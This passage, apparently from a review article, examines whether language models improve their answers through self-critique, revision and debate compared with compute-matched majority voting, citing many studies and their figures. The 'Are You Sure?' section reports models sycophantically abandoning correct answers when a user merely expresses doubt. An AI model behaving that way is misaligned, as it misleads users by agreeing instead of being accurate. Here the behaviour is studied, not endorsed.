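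*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses a similar control for debate. Several instances of a model answered 4,900 questions, then took a second turn on those where they disagreed. In one condition, each instance only reconsidered its own answer. In the other, it also read the others' reasoning. The majority vote was right on 76.22 percent of questions before the second turn and 77.35 percent after it, in both conditions. Reading the others' reasoning used 57 percent more tokens but made the vote no more accurate than reflection alone, because it corrected 107 majority answers and replaced another 107 correct ones with wrong ones. Reflection's gain of about one point over the first vote is less certain, because the first vote did not include extra answers to match the tokens spent on reflection.

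Comparison with a trained model shows whether an untrained procedure is worth using. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains a model by having it disagree with itself. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 50.0 when it answered each question, read its own counterargument and gave a final answer. Asking it to review that answer once more raised the score to 50.1, and a vote over 64 final answers raised it to 52.2. The trained model scored 55.9. The paper does not present this as a comparison of compute, and a fair one would be difficult because training happens once, while the vote requires 64 samples for every question. The training also targeted the ability that the test measures, which a general-purpose vote could not do.

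### Rules for a fair test

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024. It found that researchers often treated three questions as one, although each needs a different experiment.

| Question | The first answer | The comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best answer unaided? | The best the model can give, using the same information as the correction | Before and after correction |
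| Can it improve its best answer with outside help, such as search results? | The best the model can give, using the same help wherever possible | Before and after correction |
| Is the final output better than what other methods produce? | Can be weak | Strong baselines at comparable cost |

The first two questions depend on what Kamoi and colleagues call the best-possible initial response. If a model could have avoided a mistake with a better prompt, fixing the mistake afterwards shows only that the first prompt was poor. Constitutional AI revised answers from a model that nobody had asked to be harmless, so its revisions can't show that revising does more than asking for harmless answers. Kamoi and colleagues found that Self-Refine's prompts for the first draft contained instructions and worked examples that did not match the task, including examples with the wrong labels, while its prompts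 for criticism and rewriting were appropriate.

A fair comparison also gives the first draft any outside information the revision uses, if that information was available before writing. RARR searches the web to find errors in an answer, but only after the answer is written. Its final answers may be good, but the difference between draft and revision mostly measures the value of searching. Running a program to find its bugs is fair, because a model can't run code it hasn't written yet.

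Kamoi and colleagues also rule out any use of the correct answers during the procedure. RCI, one method they criticise, used them to avoid revising answers that were already right, so the results could not show how often the model would have made a right answer wrong. They recommend measuring the critiques too, for example by how often they find a real error. They say that researchers who report that self-correction fails must use strong prompts for the correction and, if they leave out tools that a real user would have, must state that the conditions were weak.

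*Reflect* gives its baseline a good initial prompt, because the prompt already contains the constitution, but the baseline and the method use different amounts of compute. OPAD is compared against stronger baselines, including best-of-16 sampling.

### What counts as equal cost

Researchers can match compute only after choosing a unit of cost. Generated tokens are the easiest to count, and the total doesn't depend on how a provider stores or reuses prompts. But it leaves out reading, and a model has to read the question and the draft again before it can criticise them. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts both. For a model with P weights, it estimates the number of arithmetic operations in one call as

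2 × P × (tokens read + tokens written),

adds up all the calls, and includes those of any reward model.

A model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 trillion operations to read a 200-token question and write a 300-token answer. A 100-token critique then needs another 8.4 trillion. The critique is a third as long as the answer but takes more operations because the model first reads the 500 tokens of question and answer.

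*Refining Over Resampling* argues for refinement. Its procedure samples N solutions and then repeatedly continues, criticises and corrects each of them, so it always takes more compute than best-of-N with the same N. The paper therefore weighs the gain in accuracy against the extra operations, which helps a user decide whether refinement is worth the added compute. To find out whether more samples would have been a better use of that compute, one has to raise N for best-of-N until both methods use the same total.

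Unequal budgets can also favour voting. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), voting over six samples raised accuracy from 56.2 percent with greedy decoding to 64.9 percent, while self-reflection raised it only from 47.2 to 50.6 percent. The paper concludes that voting helps substantially and reflection marginally. That may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the vote used six solutions while reflection used a solution, a critique and a revision, and the two baselines differ by nine points.

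Even when methods generate the same number of tokens, whether debate does better depends on the method it is compared against. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) finds that, at equal token counts, debate beats a single agent allowed to write one very long chain of thought, but does no better than a vote and sometimes does worse. The advantage over a single agent conflicts with an earlier study by Tran and Kiela, who found that single agents did better than groups on questions requiring several facts.

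### Seven methods against a vote

Mirzaei matched the cost of each method separately. A 2024 study by Junlin Wang and colleagues had already found that majority vote often beat more elaborate methods under a shared limit on queries or tokens, but it used 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, the set of competition problems. The comparison works as follows:

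1. The model writes 16 independent solutions to each question, and the program records their lengths.
2. For several values of N from 1 to 16, the program draws N of the solutions at random, takes a vote and adds up the tokens. It averages 200 such draws. The results form a curve of accuracy against cost.
3. The model runs the method under test, and the program counts every token it generates, including critiques and discussion.
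4. The program reads the vote's accuracy at the same cost off the curve, interpolating between the two nearest values of N.

A model with 7 billion weights solved 66.7 percent of the MATH-500 problems using Self-Refine and generated an average of 2,627 tokens per problem. A single sampled solution took 536 tokens, so about 4.9 samples use the same number of tokens. With that many tokens, voting over samples scores 73.0 percent, which is 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine (95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 11.1).

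One greedy chain of thought also scored 66.7 percent, with only 543 tokens, so Self-Refine appears to do no harm when compared with this weaker control. Only the comparison with the vote shows what the other 2,000 tokens could have achieved. Self-Refine scored exactly the same as the single chain in five of the six combinations of model and test.

The other methods were Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan first; Reflexion; a version of Reflexion that always retries three times; best-of-eight, in which the model chooses the winner; and debate among three agents. Mirzaei ran only four of the seven methods on the largest model, so there are 36 comparisons in total. The table gives each method's lead over voting at the same cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and questions.

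| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Reflexion, always retrying | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
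| Best of eight, chosen by the model | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

No method is significantly better than voting, and ten results are significantly worse. Only two of those ten, the deficits of 14.1 and 10.1 points, remain significant after a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the experiment can typically detect differences of five or six points or more, so any one method could still have a small benefit that the experiment missed.

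Part of the vote's advantage comes from a limit on length. Each call could generate at most 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before the answer. A vote can ignore an unfinished solution, but a method that returns only one solution gets the question wrong if that solution is unfinished. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on the questions that every method had answered. With the 7B model, that left 109 of the 150 MATH-500 problems. Self-Refine's deficit fell from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, and best-of-eight became significantly better than voting, by 2.7 points. With the 3B model, Plan-and-Solve also became significantly better than voting. These questions are easier than the full set, so neither analysis is clearly right, but the finding that nothing beats the vote depends partly on how unfinished answers are scored.

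Mirzaei separates methods that count answers from methods in which the model inspects its own output. Self-Refine, the always-retrying Reflexion and best-of-eight belong to the second group, and all 18 of their comparisons are negative. But Mirzaei formed this group after seeing the results and after correcting a scoring error that treated best-of-eight as a majority vote. The grouping planned in advance included debate instead of best-of-eight, and all 16 of its comparisons are also negative. That is reassuring, but these comparisons share the same questions and voting curve, so they are less independent than 16 separate experiments.

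### Picking a solution or counting answers

Best-of-eight allows a more direct test. The model writes eight solutions, reads them and chooses the one it judges most likely to be correct. A program can also count the answers in the same eight solutions and pick the most common one, so the two methods differ only in how they choose the winner. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy in percent. The last column covers only the questions where exactly one of the two winners was right, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

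| Model and test | Model picks | Counting | Questions with different winners | Model's pick was the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | 30 | 2 of 16 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 55 | 2 of 21 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | 17 | 3 of 14 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 48 | 1 of 28 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | 8 | 1 of 5 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 24 | 2 of 6 |

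Counting is significantly better for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the gap is one or two points and could be chance. Mirzaei argues that the gap shrinks because the larger model usually picks the most common answer anyway, and that the model is still usually wrong when it picks a different one. The table supports the first claim well, but the second rests on 11 questions for the 7B model, which is too few to predict what a much larger model would do.

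The smallest model chose the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time, so it may have done little judging. Its scores of 71.3 and 46.7 percent are close to the 70.1 and 44.1 percent of a single random sample. On MATH-500, the 3B model's picks scored below the 55.7 percent of a random sample.

The instructions may have contributed to these results, because they required the model to reply with only the number of the best solution, which left no room to work through the solutions in writing. Mirzaei acknowledges that a more detailed rubric or a separate score for each solution might work better. The results apply to a self-check that uses little compute, the kind many users would try first.

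Counting only generated tokens favoured best-of-eight, because the model has to read all eight solutions before it picks one. Mirzaei reconstructed the prompts and found that the model read between 1.25 and 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote with this method, compared with at most 0.37 with voting. Including this input increased the largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Voting would also be faster, since a provider can generate all the samples at once, while each critique has to wait for a draft.

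These results come from one preprint, which tested one family of models with at most 7 billion parameters and weights compressed to 8 bits. Mirzaei ran each method once, with one set of prompts. Both tests use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so the study is strong evidence about how to run a comparison but much weaker evidence about self-critique in general.

### When there is nothing to count

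The strongest method that critique is compared against is voting, which works in mathematics but can't choose among chatbot replies that all differ in wording. Mirzaei points out that on open-ended tasks the practical alternative may be as weak as taking one sample at random, which self-criticism could well beat.

A control can also draw several samples and choose one by a method other than counting answers. *ModeX* (2026) proposes a way to choose among samples without a separate evaluator and compares it with several alternatives on news summaries, programs and mathematics. These include the average of 16 single answers, Self-Refine with four rewrites, and a judge model that picks from 4 or 16 candidates. Two others use the model's own probabilities to pick the output with the highest confidence. The reference standard is a reward model that picks from 16 samples.

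If best-of-16 sampling with a reward model beats self-critique, the reward model's training on people's preferences may be the reason. To isolate the effect of rewriting, the same frozen model should score the samples with the rubric it uses for critique. A user who has a reward model and only wants the best replies should instead compare self-critique against best-of-16 with that reward model.

### A drafting procedure for groups

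The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in October 2024, applies drafting, critique and revision to political disagreement. Its name refers to the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised communication as a way to reach mutual understanding. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describe the main steps:

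1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model predicts how much each participant would like each candidate, based on the participant's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the top few statements themselves.
5. The participants write critiques of the winning statement.
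6. The language model uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the selection starts again.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) used the procedure as a baseline for its own methods, which search for a good statement token by token. In this version, a frozen model also wrote the critiques on behalf of the participants. That makes it fairly similar to Self-Refine, except that the criticism comes from several assigned points of view.

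A statement's score depends on how surprising the statement would be coming from each participant. Given one participant's opinion, a model assigns a probability to each token of the group statement. The perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If every token has a probability of 1/2 given Anna's opinion and 1/8 given Ben's, the perplexities are 2 and 8. The statement's score is the highest perplexity, 8 in this case, so a lower score means that the least satisfied participant is better off.

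In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements, and both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B scored them. The table shows the average scores as the number of candidates, N, grows.

| N | Habermas Machine, Gemma score | Best-of-N, Gemma score | Habermas Machine, Llama score | Best-of-N, Llama score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.54 | 18.59 | 12.20 | 11.92 |
| 3 | 19.14 | 11.99 | 13.69 | 9.14 |
| 5 | 17.11 | 9.75 | 12.48 | 7.67 |
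| 10 | 17.38 | 9.03 | 11.73 | 7.67 |
| 20 | 19.61 | 6.92 | 13.37 | 7.32 |
| 50 | 15.55 | 7.43 | 12.82 | 7.58 |

Blair and Larson write that best-of-N has lower perplexity than the Habermas Machine at every N, but at N = 1 on the Gemma score, the Habermas Machine has the lower perplexity, 15.54 compared with 18.59. The scores vary so much between runs that this difference means little. N = 1 is still the most informative row about critique, because best-of-1 is just one ordinary statement. A round of critique and revision scored roughly the same as no revision. All of best-of-N's gains at larger N come from selection.

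Best-of-N keeps the statement with the lowest worst-case perplexity, which is the same kind of score the evaluation uses. The Habermas Machine keeps the statement that wins a simulated election, so the comparison favors Best-of-N. The Llama score is a partial check, since it comes from a model that did not write the statements. Best-of-N still improves on Llama, but its score falls by only 36 percent from N = 1 to N = 50, compared with 60 percent on Gemma.

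A third check has less in common with the selection rule. GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, and Blair and Larson recorded the worst rank each statement received. Best-of-50 did best, with an average worst rank of 3.33. With five candidates each, best-of-N averaged 5.33 and the Habermas Machine 5.40, so the large lead that best-of-5 had on perplexity nearly disappeared with a different judge. The Habermas Machine also used more compute at the same N, because it wrote critiques and a second set of candidates. With equal compute, best-of-N would have had more samples.

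Perplexity may also reward statements that are merely predictable. In a test with opinions from 41 residents of Warren County, Kentucky, the Habermas Machine's statement called for traffic cameras, arts education, protection for tenants and support for refugees, and had a perplexity of 14.08. A statement from one of Blair and Larson's search methods used more general wording about housing, transport, infrastructure and inclusion, and had a perplexity of 3.29. When Blair and Larson compared a similar measure with the ratings that 42 people had given to statements on abortion, the correlation was somewhat low. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the original Habermas Machine experiments asked people directly, and more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements. Neither result shows whether people would prefer the machine's statements to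 the best of 50 samples.

### Best-of-N with a limit on harm

A company usually wants replies that are both helpful and harmless, and a single score can hide a trade between the two. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harm, c, and ranks each reply by

r − λ × c.

The weight λ sets how much a reply's harm, c, counts against its helpfulness, r, in the score r − λc. If one reply has r = 3 and c = 2, and another has r = 2 and c = 0, the first scores higher when λ is 0. At λ = 0.6 the first scores 1.8 and the second still scores 2, so the second ranks higher. The procedure, LARA, uses a small set of sample requests to find the λ that keeps average harm within a chosen limit while reducing helpfulness the least.

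The researchers applied this score to best-of-N and to three methods that guide each token, including ARGS. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on 1,024 requests and used separate reward and cost models for the evaluation, which avoids the most direct form of the problem in Blair and Larson's experiment. For Llama, best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that don't train the model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which does train the model, and about as harmless. The guided methods were less helpful than the ordinary model. A model trained with Safe-RLHF, which also scores helpfulness and harm separately, did best overall.

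The researchers did not test critique and revision, so their results don't show how it compares with other methods. But the results are a reason to compare any new method for reducing harm with best-of-N as well as with a trained model.

### Judges with preferences of their own

The same study compared its evaluation models with GPT-4o-mini, which rated every reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, while the corresponding scores from the separate evaluation models had a correlation of only 0.13. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N also barely changed with λ, although it rated the guided methods' replies as more harmless at higher values of λ. Both of its ratings seem to have largely measured general quality, so a judge like this may rate a reply as more harmless if a critique makes it more fluent.

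Mirzaei cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues on judges that favour whichever candidate comes first. The same study warned that judges may also favour longer answers and answers they generated themselves. Length is a particular problem for critique, because revision tends to add material. Self-Refine's reply about table tennis gained a question and a suggestion, and Reflect's reply about buying a gun gained a paragraph. These additions may be useful, but a judge that favours longer answers would reward them even if they weren't.

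A simple control for length is to have the model expand its draft to the length of the revised reply, without a critique or a principle, and have the judge compare the expanded draft with the revised reply. To control for order, the program can show the judge each pair twice with the positions swapped and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Using a judge from another model family, as Bell and colleagues did, reduces the risk that the judge favours replies in its own style.

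A judge may also favour replies that mention each principle explicitly, and *Reflect* suggests that its own judge may have done so. One way to check is to ask people which reply they would rather receive, without showing them the principles.

### Critique prompts that nobody tuned

A critique method can do badly in a comparison because its own prompts are poor, or do well because the initial prompt was poor. The original Self-Refine gave the model worked examples of useful criticism, whereas Mirzaei's version asked it to point out any errors and to be specific and brief. The Reflexion prompt made the model commit to a verdict of correct or incorrect before writing a sentence of reasoning. These are reasonable short versions of the methods, but they may not be the best ones.

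Adapting a baseline's prompts can change the result of a comparison substantially. Self-Refine left fewer violations than Reflect on the unusual principles, but only after *Reflect* adapted Self-Refine's prompts. The original prompts were written for a different goal, so without the changes the paper could have reported an easy win.

Mirzaei fixed all the settings in advance because choosing the best ones on the test questions would require the correct answers. Tuning on separate practice questions would avoid that problem. Researchers could put equal effort into tuning the prompts for critique, for revision without critique and for the scorer, then keep them all unchanged during the test. They could also publish how often each critique prompt finds a real error, so readers could see whether the critic in a method that did worse was able to find errors.

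## When a model can find and fix its own errors

A critic that finds real errors can still lower a model's accuracy, because it may also object to correct answers. How much these false alarms lower accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with.

### The break-even point

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Revision spoils a share h of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones. Accuracy afterwards is

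a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c.

Revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, so (1 − a) × c must be larger than a × h. In other words,

c / h > a / (1 − a).

For a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the repair rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate. If revision spoils 10 percent of the right answers, the model loses 8 of them and has to repair 8 of its 20 wrong answers to get back to 80. The table shows how quickly the requirement rises.

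| First answers right | Repair rate needed, as a multiple of the spoiling rate | Repair rate needed if revision spoils 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 5 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 | 20 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 | 45 percent |
| 95 percent | 19 | 95 percent |
| 98 percent | 49 | Impossible |

The same critic can therefore raise a model's score on a hard test and lower it on an easy one. The two rates also vary with the model and the questions. A strong model's remaining errors tend to be the difficult ones, so it probably repairs a smaller share of them, even though it must repair a larger share for critique to help.

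### What correct answers give away

In an influential Google DeepMind paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

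| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Model decides, one round | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Using the correct answers to decide when the model should try again helps in two ways. The model never revises an answer that is already right, so accuracy cannot fall. Each request for another attempt also reveals that the last answer was wrong, which rules out one option on a multiple-choice question. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Random guessing among the remaining options would raise GPT-3.5's initial accuracy of 75.8 percent to 87.9 percent after two more tries. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent, so elimination could account for 12.1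 points of its 13.9-point gain.

Without that help, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its score on CommonSenseQA in one round, so it must have changed at least 49.7 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards another option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three times in four, and when it changed one, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

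The wording of the request changed how much accuracy the models lost. When the researchers told Llama-2 that its answer could be either correct or incorrect and asked for any serious problems, its GSM8K score fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent in one round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, the score fell to 58.0 in the first round and 41.5 in the second. None of the three prompts they tried made either Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's smallest drop was half a point, or one question out of 200, so "no effect" describes that model's result as well as "harm" does. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that negative prompts encourage over-criticism. It also says the decision to correct is so unstable that such methods often have to run at temperature zero to keep random variation from reversing it.

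Huang and colleagues also reran Self-Refine's concept-list task. With the original prompts, the loop raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8 percent, and the loop lowered this to 75.1. So even on a task where checking is easy, much of the gain came from instructions that the first prompt should have included.

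Debate did no better in their tests. Three copies of GPT-3.5 solved 83.0 percent of GSM8K problems after two rounds of debate, while a vote over the same number of answers solved 88.2 percent.

### Are you sure?

Models also abandon right answers when challenged without being given a reason. In *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting a logical fallacy or picking the true statement from a list. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with replies like "Are you sure?" The models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent.

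All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, yet all ten became less accurate. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, a ratio of 2.9. But 88.4 percent of its answers were right at the start, and at that level the break-even formula requires a ratio of at least 7.6 to avoid losing accuracy. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, the formula predicts a loss of 5.7 points, and the measured loss was 6.4. GPT-4 could distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones to some extent, but not well enough for changing them to improve its accuracy.

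Accuracy fell more when the challenge expressed disagreement. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9, although neither contains any information about the question. Laban and colleagues see this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to think. A critique prompt that sounds like disagreement could likewise raise the spoiling rate without making the model any better at spotting errors.

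These models were from 2023, and their first answers had a median length of ten words. The losses may be smaller for models that reason before they answer, because they have written working to check when a user challenges them.

### Finding the error and fixing it

Correcting an answer takes two skills, noticing an error and fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these skills separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first mistaken step in each chain, and for the fifth, a program did most of the marking. In one chain, the model was sorting "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", and it left "hypochlorite" out of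 its list at the fourth step.

The annotators had no special training and agreed almost perfectly. The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, found the step with the error, or correctly reported that there was no error, in 52.87 percent of cases. PaLM 2 scored about 25 percent on its own reasoning chains, and GPT-3.5 scored about 15 percent.

When Tyen and colleagues asked about each step separately instead of showing the whole chain at once, the models raised more false alarms on chains without a mistake. They suggest this is because each extra check gives the model another chance to object. If a model wrongly objected to 5 percent of correct steps, it would raise at least one false alarm in 46 percent of flawless 12-step chains (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46), and 12 steps is about the average for word sorting. These false alarms add directly to h.

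The models were much better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. When the program gave the model the location of the first mistake and had it try again from that step, accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little effect on answers that had been right. This is good evidence that the models can repair mistakes, but the set-up made it easier to show a gain. The annotations that supplied the location also showed the model whether there was a mistake at all. And in four of the five tasks, 85 percent of the chains ended in a wrong answer, so accuracy would have risen even if the model had corrected wrong answers at only a fifth of the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

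A small classifier trained to find mistakes on other tasks located them better than a large prompted model did. Training a model to find mistakes therefore seems to matter more than using a bigger one.

### Detecting a flaw without being able to name it

A model that detects a flaw in an answer may still fail to describe it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on three tasks: answering a question, judging whether an answer has any flaw, and writing a criticism of it. Most questions called for a summary of some aspect of a text. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The useful criticism was that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft.

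For the yes-or-no judgement, the researchers used the model's probabilities instead of its text:

flaw score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

A model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "Yes, this answer has a flaw" and then criticize a harmless sentence. One model had learned all the tasks together, so it should have been able to draw on any flaw that influenced its yes-or-no judgement when it wrote its criticism. But the researchers found no clear trend of written criticism catching up with detection as models got larger. They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words.

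This matters for any loop that uses the written critique to decide whether to revise. A model may write "Everything looks good" because it failed to put a flaw it detected into words. A program with access to token probabilities could use the flaw score to decide instead, but the score would be little help in telling the model what to fix.

Saunders and colleagues had their models rewrite summaries. Criticism helped more than a direct request for a better version, but only when the program sampled several criticisms and kept a good one. Small models did not improve with either method. Human evaluators benefited more than these results might suggest, finding about 50 percent more flaws with the criticisms than without them. A person can check a criticism against the text and reject it if it is wrong, while a model that accepts it without checking will act on it.

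### Errors in someone else's text

A model that fails to correct itself may lack the necessary knowledge, or may have it and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one condition, the user states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the test program starts the model's reply with that statement and lets the model continue. If the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user, it evidently has the knowledge but doesn't use it to correct itself.

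The blind spot is the share of this ability that goes missing:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after the user's error and 28 percent after its own, the blind spot is 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was close to this, at 64.5 percent. The errors ranged from trivial ones, like the sum, to slips in long mathematical solutions. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 percent.

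Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui traces this to training data. In most ordinary collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no "wait", "however" or similar sign of second thoughts. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median reply contains 30 of them in one and 170 in the other, so a model trained on such text writes "Wait" on its own.

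Every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so it measures only repairs, and a word that made a model doubt everything would score well. Someone who added "Wait" to all of a model's replies would also need to know how many answers it makes the model change from right to wrong, and the "Are you sure?" experiments give reason to worry about that.

A more serious limit is that Tsui's main results depend on errors the model did not make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. So the blind spot is real, but it seems to account for a small part of the errors people encounter. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a likely reason for much of the rest: when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot supply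 the missing knowledge.

Anyone who builds a critique loop may still improve it by simply putting the draft in a new message as if somebody else had written it. Self-Refine's feedback prompt already does something like this. The benefit will probably be modest, given the low figure for natural errors.

### One critic on easy and hard questions

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, they compare a range of correction methods on the seven tests in their benchmark, CorrectBench, and conclude that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they directly measured the repair and spoiling rates for Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft, and for RARR, which searches the web instead.

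| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Helps if first accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 40.8 percent | 7.5 percent | 84.5 percent |
| RARR | 47.1 percent | 4.5 percent | 91.3 percent |

The last column is c / (c + h), from the break-even formula. The search results improved both rates, as one would expect from outside information.

The rates for the individual tests show how much starting accuracy matters. On GPQA, Claude started at 32.3 percent, and its rates imply a gain of about 19 points from Chain-of-Verification. On HotpotQA, it started at 88.3 percent and repaired a larger share of its errors, 52.1 percent, but the implied gain is only 0.2 points.

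The large gains on GPQA may not reflect better reasoning. The average first score across models was 18.56 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so something other than reasoning, perhaps the format, must have gone wrong in many first answers. A second pass could fix that without any insight into science. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised the average from 86.5 to 91.7 percent, but the baseline was a plain prompt, and a single chain of thought reached 92.0 percent. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Self-Refine clearly beat chain of thought, with 81.8 percent against 72.6. The benchmark has only about 100 questions per test and doesn't include a vote using equal compute, the control that Self-Refine failed to beat in Mirzaei's experiments. It is therefore more useful for comparing correction methods with each other than for showing that correction is worth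 the extra compute.

The benefit of outside information is clearest with Reflexion, which lowered the average GSM8K score by 18.8 points without tools but raised it by 3.4 points with them.

### Models that already check themselves

Models trained to reason at length often question their own steps before they answer, so an outside critique loop may repeat work they have already done. Tie and colleagues find only marginal gains for such models and attribute this to a performance ceiling. Their main example, DeepSeek-V3, is weak evidence because it is a general model that learned some habits of checking from a reasoning model. It also had high first scores on most of the tests, which alone would leave little to repair. QwQ-32B, which was built for reasoning, gained considerably on most tests. But its first scores included 63.4 percent on GSM8K, where the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.6,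 and 19.9 percent on the HumanEval programming problems, where Llama scored 73.4. Scores this low suggest that its first attempts were badly configured, so the gains from repairing them are weak evidence about critique.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026) reports a small experiment that gives clearer evidence of how a good critique can help a reasoning model. Olmo-3-32B-Think criticised 55 of its own wrong solutions to 39 problems, with access to the correct solutions. The program cut each wrong solution at the first sentence the critique flagged, inserted the critique and a cue to correct the reasoning, and let the model continue eight times. The control cut the solution at a fixed point and inserted only the cue. On the 19 problems the model had never solved in eight ordinary attempts, it succeeded about twice as often with the critique as in the control.

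A reasoning model can use a criticism that it would not have come up with alone. But the critic in this experiment had read the correct solution, and its comments may have given parts of it away. The researchers say the gain is not evidence of unaided self-correction. The experiment also starts only from wrong solutions, so it doesn't test whether criticism would lead the model to change right answers to wrong ones.

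### A supervisor that criticises every step

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for critique. One model, the actor, writes a solution in steps. A supervisor, usually a stronger model, criticises the individual steps, and the actor writes a new solution with the old one and the criticism in its prompt. This repeats for up to four rounds, or until a stopping rule applies. Because the criticism addresses individual steps, the actor can keep the good part of a solution and change only what follows the error.

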